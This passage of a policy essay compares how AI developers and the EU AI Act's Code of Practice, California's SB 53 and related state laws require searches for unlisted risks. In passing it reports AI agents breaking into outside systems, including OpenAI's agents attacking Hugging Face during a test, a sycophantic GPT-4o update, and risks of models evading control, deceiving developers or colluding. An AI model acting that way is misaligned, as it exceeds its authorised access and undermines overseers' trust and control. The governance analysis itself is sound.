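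OpenAI's documents also show how little a company may do after it lists a risk. In the May 2026 text, OpenAI sets three tiers of danger for cyberattack, for chemical and biological weapons, and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and says monitoring after release may work better than tests before it. That may well be right for influence operations, which involve many accounts and real audiences. But under this approach, no test result for manipulation could stop a release, just as when the risk was not listed.

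Persuasion was already a known risk, so a search for new risks would not have kept it on OpenAI's list. A developer that adopted SaferAI's search but kept all five of OpenAI's tests could find several serious new risks each year and never set a threshold for any of them, because the tests could still exclude each one.

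## Does any law require developers to look beyond a list?

The European Union comes closest to requiring developers to look beyond a list. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess "systemic" risks, not only those on a list, and a voluntary code describes how to search for risks beyond four named ones. California's SB 53 doesn't require such a search, and its definition of catastrophic risk works much like a closed list. New York and Illinois have followed California.

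### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack.

Under the EU AI Act, a risk counts as systemic if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the businesses that build on a model. A harm that nobody has yet described could meet all these conditions, but the Act doesn't explain how a company should find such a harm.

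The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is much more detailed. Independent experts drafted it, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. One part, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, applies to models with systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have such models.

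OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta refused to sign in July 2025. It must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does, and the Commission has said it will check non-signatories more strictly, according to *AI Act* by the law firm UGGC Avocats.

### How signatories must identify risks

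Every signatory must assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. SaferAI's graders look for the same four. Signatories must also follow a structured process to find other systemic risks.

The company starts by listing harms that the model could do to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must draw on a long set of examples in the Code, including major accidents, damage to public mental health, and the concentration of power. It must also consider incidents and near misses involving its own and similar models, and any relevant warnings from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

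The company also has to gather information that isn't about any particular model. The Code suggests methods such as literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts, expert panels and interviews with ordinary people, but it doesn't require a company to use all of them.

Next, the company analyses each risk on its list, including where the risk might come from. The Code gives an explicitly non-exhaustive list of 37 possible sources: 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies, and 13 features of the model's release and surroundings. They include the ability to recognise a test, a tendency to collude with other AI systems, and access to tools. A team could use these somewhat like the guide words in a HAZOP, asking what each would mean for its own model.

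Finally, the company decides which of the listed risks are systemic and writes scenarios for how each could cause harm. The number and detail of the scenarios must be "appropriate", which leaves the company a lot of discretion.

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot and worries that lonely users will come to depend on it. Public mental health is among the Code's examples, so the company should consider the risk. But people also became attached to older, weaker chatbots, so the company could argue that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models and drop it. The experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

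This condition resembles OpenAI's "net new" test and could exclude many of the harms that open-ended testing has found so far. It is less likely to exclude a surprising new ability, the kind of discovery SaferAI worries about most.

### Open-ended testing comes late

The Code requires signatories to include open-ended testing in their model evaluations, "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties." This commitment is stronger than any SaferAI found in the twelve frameworks.

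However, the requirement comes in the part of the Code about analysing risks that the company has already identified. A company could explore its model freely for unexpected routes to a cyberattack, do the same for the other three named risks, and never look for a new domain of risk. If testers happened to find one anyway, the company couldn't properly ignore it in its next assessment, because the Code requires it to take relevant information about its model into account when it compiles its list of risks.

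The AI Office could publish guidance that settles how wide the testing has to be. It has started to get help with other parts of the Code, such as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which interprets the rules on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk.

The Code is more helpful on updates to existing models. If a deliberate change seriously undermines a company's case that a model's risks are acceptable, the company must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. The Code gives further training that alters a model's tendencies as an example of such a change. This rule might have covered the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, but only if OpenAI had regarded sycophancy as relevant to a systemic risk.

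### Who sees the reasons for leaving a risk out?

Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the AI Office a report describing how it identified risks. The Code doesn't explicitly require the report to explain why the signatory rejected a risk. But the signatory must keep a record of the "key decisions" in its risk assessment and provide it if the AI Office asks.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that companies don't have to disclose their safety choices, such as when to stop testing, as decisions. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. The complaint is too broad if it includes what signatories tell the AI Office, because the Office can ask them for key decisions. It is fairer about what the public can see, since signatories have to publish only a summary of their framework and reports, and only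 as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Signatories to the code must normally have independent evaluators test a model. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, describes exceptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe and for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. After release, signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. A company can't normally hold back these evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. SaferAI's current criteria on unknown risks contain no such protection.

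### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order changes and impose fines. Under Article 101 of the Act, a fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set concerned safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55, which includes the duty to assess and reduce such risks. The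 Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who could warn it about risks that a company chose not to list.

The Commission spoke more sternly after AI agents broke into outside systems. On 11 September a spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents, though lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reached (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews).

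In November the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The question about risk assessment is the closest to SaferAI's demand, but it concerns what the companies learned from past incidents, not how they look for dangers beforehand.

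The AI Office also depends heavily on what companies tell it. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders that warns that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and asks the EU to build the capacity to check them. This reliance is a particular problem for unknown risks, because an official can rerun a test of a model's hacking ability but would find it harder to verify that a team searched seriously and found nothing.

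In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code wrote that nobody at the AI Office had the job of scanning the frontier of AI development, and they recommended a foresight unit. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser, and in November 2026 it gave an advisory body an overview of new capabilities and incidents. These steps should help, since the Code relies on the Office to pass on warnings about new risks.

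### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law's main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

Under the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material". It must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. And the incident must involve a model doing at least one of these things:

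- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Even an enormous harm can therefore fall outside the definition. Deaths from a slow campaign against vaccines would be excluded because they wouldn't come from a single incident. The definition also seems to exclude an attack in which a criminal gang uses a model to write ransomware and closely directs the operation, because humans would be overseeing the model. All nine of SaferAI's models of cyberattack begin with a human attacker, so the statute may miss much of what researchers usually mean by AI-enabled cybercrime.

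The definition leaves room to look for new ways harm could occur. A model could evade control in many ways, and a developer can hardly assess that risk well without trying to think of them. The word "foreseeable" doesn't necessarily excuse a company that failed to look, since courts often ask what a reasonable person could have foreseen. But neither point implies a duty to search for other kinds of catastrophe.

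SB 53 was deliberately narrow. An analysis by the California Legislature describes it as taking a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency, and as much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise notes that the law concentrates on catastrophes rather than bias, misinformation or privacy.

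### What a Californian framework must contain

A framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models, and incident response. None of the ten is a process for discovering new kinds of risk, and the company doesn't have to explain why a risk is absent.

Two of the subjects a framework must cover could still help. A company must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, which is relevant because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test rather than after a public release. The company must also describe what would lead it to update the framework, and it could list the discovery of a new risk as one reason.

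The company has to review the framework every year and publish a justification for any material change within 30 days. Under that rule, OpenAI would probably have had to explain why it dropped its search for "unknown unknowns".

California has no similar routine for reviewing its list. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". That review doesn't cover the definition of "catastrophic risk". The legislature could change that definition at any time, but no agency has the job of telling legislators that a new kind of danger has appeared.

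Incident reports are unlikely to cover everything the list leaves out. Companies have to report harm from a catastrophic risk, certain deaths and injuries, and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. They usually wouldn't have to report a near miss that falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk. The European Code is broader, since its reporting rules cover serious harm to mental health, and signatories have to consider near misses when they identify risks.

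The advocacy group ARI thinks transparency may not be enough to protect the public from unexpected dangers. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), it calls for a federal law that would let government experts plan for emergencies and respond to them. Such a law would limit the damage from a risk nobody had found, though it wouldn't make anyone more likely to find it.

### New York and Illinois

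SB 53 inspired the approach of both New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Similar laws in several states make it harder for a developer to avoid publishing a framework, but they don't necessarily widen the range of risks it must cover. If a state copies California's definition of catastrophic risk, its law will leave out the same risks, and a company that already complies with one such law will have little legal reason to look for more risks in order to comply with another.

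### How the rules compare with SaferAI's demand

| | SaferAI's demand | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named risks | The main risks in the literature | Four compulsory risks, plus examples to consider | Three kinds of model behaviour, with a minimum scale of harm |
| Duty to search | Open-ended search before release, by staff and outsiders | Structured process for finding other systemic risks; open-ended testing within each identified risk | None |
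| Duty to explain exclusions | Yes, in the framework | Not explicit, but the AI Office can ask for key decisions | None |
| Publication | Details in the public framework | Full documents to the AI Office; public summary where necessary | Public framework and summaries of assessments, with some redactions |
| Outside check | A second search by outsiders | Independent evaluators, with exceptions; the AI Office can run its own tests | The company describes its use of outsiders; no compulsory audit |
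| Penalty | A low score | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for breaching the Act | Up to $1 million per violation |

An earlier version of California's SB 53, which a committee of the state Assembly analysed, would have created a stronger outside check by requiring yearly third-party audits from 2030. The auditors would have checked whether a company followed its own safety protocols, so they wouldn't have objected if those protocols didn't include a search for risks beyond a list.

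The Code comes much closer to SaferAI's position, but most of the disclosure it requires is private. A company could run an excellent search, describe it fully to the AI Office, and still score 0% with SaferAI because its public framework doesn't mention the search.

### Have the laws changed what companies write?

The clearest change is that OpenAI returned manipulation to its list, which Maynard credits to regulators. European regulators probably deserve most of the credit, because the Code names manipulation and SB 53's definition doesn't.

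OpenAI may not have done everything the Code requires. Signatories must set measurable tiers of danger for each of the four named risks, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, its public compliance document, sets none for manipulation. That doesn't prove a breach, because the Code allows a public summary and OpenAI may have given the AI Office more than it published.

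The duty to search has had less visible effect. OpenAI still describes its process for identifying risks much as it did before the Code existed, and its limit to "foreseeable and material" risks matches California's definition. Companies seem to add a risk to their lists fairly reliably when a law names it, but there is much less evidence that they change how they describe their process when a law requires one.

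Stelling and colleagues judged Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework less comprehensive than the company's older voluntary policy. If they were right, Anthropic was already promising more voluntarily than it thought a compliance document had to include. The law would then set a minimum for companies that promise less, but would not have pushed Anthropic to look further.

It is still early to judge SB 53. Singer and colleagues, in the Carnegie report, call its approach "trust but verify," meaning that companies design their own risk management and disclose evidence about it, and government bodies check their claims. They think California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be, and that it needs better ways to evaluate models and more information about serious incidents.

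More detailed disclosures would help with the risks that companies already assess, but a company that has never looked for a risk has no evidence about it to disclose. If California asked for more detail about how each company decides what to assess, officials could at least see which risks nobody had looked for.

### Do penalties discourage promises?

In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company promises that six people will search for unknown risks for four weeks before each release, then stops after three weeks to meet a deadline, it may have broken the law. A competitor that promised no search could release its model the same day without risking that penalty.

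The penalty could therefore discourage the specific promises that SaferAI wants. The law firm ZwillGen warns in its guide *Artificial intelligence* that misleading statements in a framework may now lead to civil liability. SB 53 protects statements made reasonably and in good faith, but that protection doesn't cover failing to follow the framework.

Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. This uncertainty makes vague wording more attractive. A company that writes "we may consider further testing" can hardly be shown to have violated its framework, and a regulator has little to check.

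Companies can also separate their legal promises from their voluntary ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a compliance document alongside an older safety policy. This may be just a convenient way to comply with two sets of laws, but it could also let a company argue that only the compliance document is enforceable. That argument might fail, because SB 53 defines a framework broadly enough that an older policy could qualify, and its ban on misleading statements isn't limited to one document.

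The penalty's small size weakens the argument that it deters companies from making promises. These duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so $1 million is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue. A company could lose far more from bad publicity or a lawsuit after an accident. But a small penalty also gives a company little reason to keep a promise that has become inconvenient.

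The better reply is that the problem comes from penalising broken promises without requiring any particular promise. Europe avoids part of it, because a signatory has to follow a process for identifying other risks however little it says in public. A company that refuses to sign must still assess systemic risks. California could do something similar by adding an eleventh subject to its list, requiring a company to describe how it looks for catastrophic risks that its framework doesn't yet cover. A company that left this out would then be breaking the law, though its answer could still be very modest.
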